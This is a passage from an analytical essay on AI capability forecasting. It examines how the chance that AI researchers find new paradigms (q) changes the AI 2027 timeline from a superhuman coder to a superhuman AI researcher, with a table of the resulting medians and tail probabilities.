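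To get around the shortage of feedback, Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that a company could take a model whose training data end six months ago and ask it to predict the most promising breakthroughs since then. They concede that establishing the right answers seems very hard. The method would teach the model to recognise breakthroughs that human researchers noticed within six months, but many of the most important ideas take longer to be noticed.

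Speed helps more directly. If a long bet needs three years of a researcher's thinking, an AI that works 30 times as fast can do that thinking in about five weeks and find out sooner whether the bet was good. A company with tens of thousands of copies could also put a tenth of them on unfashionable ideas without giving up its ordinary research, whereas a person who spends three years on a failed idea may damage her career. Amodei's account of reinforcement learning suggests that a promising new approach can show its value on a small budget. These advantages raise *q*, but only for bets that consist mainly of thinking and small tests. If an approach works only at frontier scale, testing it takes chips that other bets also need.

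The evidence fits a *q* below 1 better than a *q* of 1, because every measured tendency of current AI systems is towards nearby, feasible and similar ideas. It doesn't support a *q* near 0, because faster thinking and many parallel bets should help somewhat with any search, and people also learn from past work, follow fashions and get poor feedback on long bets.

### Which parts of a forecast change

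We can add random arrivals to AI 2027's step from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher. Combining Kokotajlo and Lifland's cases with the calendar-time formula given earlier reproduces their published median of 0.3 years. For the table, we then replace only the 30% scientific case with a shift that people would find once in eight years on average. We keep the speed-up at 5 until the shift arrives and add no time for tests.

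| Treatment of the scientific case | Median (years) | 90th percentile (years) | Chance of more than one year | Chance of more than three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in AI 2027 | 0.30 | 1.1 | 11% | under 1% |
| Random shift, *q* = 1 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 22% | 5% |
| Random shift, *q* = 0.5 | 0.36 | 4.0 | 28% | 13% |

The median moves by only two or three weeks because Kokotajlo and Lifland think a scientific obstacle is unlikely (30%), and the result is still quick in the other 70% of cases. The 90th percentile doubles or nearly quadruples, and the chance of a stall longer than three years rises from well under 1% to between 5% and 13%.

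AI would still improve during a stall, because a real company would keep buying chips. At METR's starting rate, those purchases alone would raise effective compute 2.6-fold a year. More compute might also make a new approach workable.

The median changes a lot only for a forecaster who is confident that the company needs several new approaches. For someone sure that three lie between the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, a *q* of one half puts the median at more than four years, compared with under one year for the same amount of human work done smoothly. A forecaster who sees only a 30% chance that the company needs any new approaches will have almost the same median as one who has never considered paradigm shifts. The two will differ only in the probability they give to a takeoff that starts quickly and then stalls for years.
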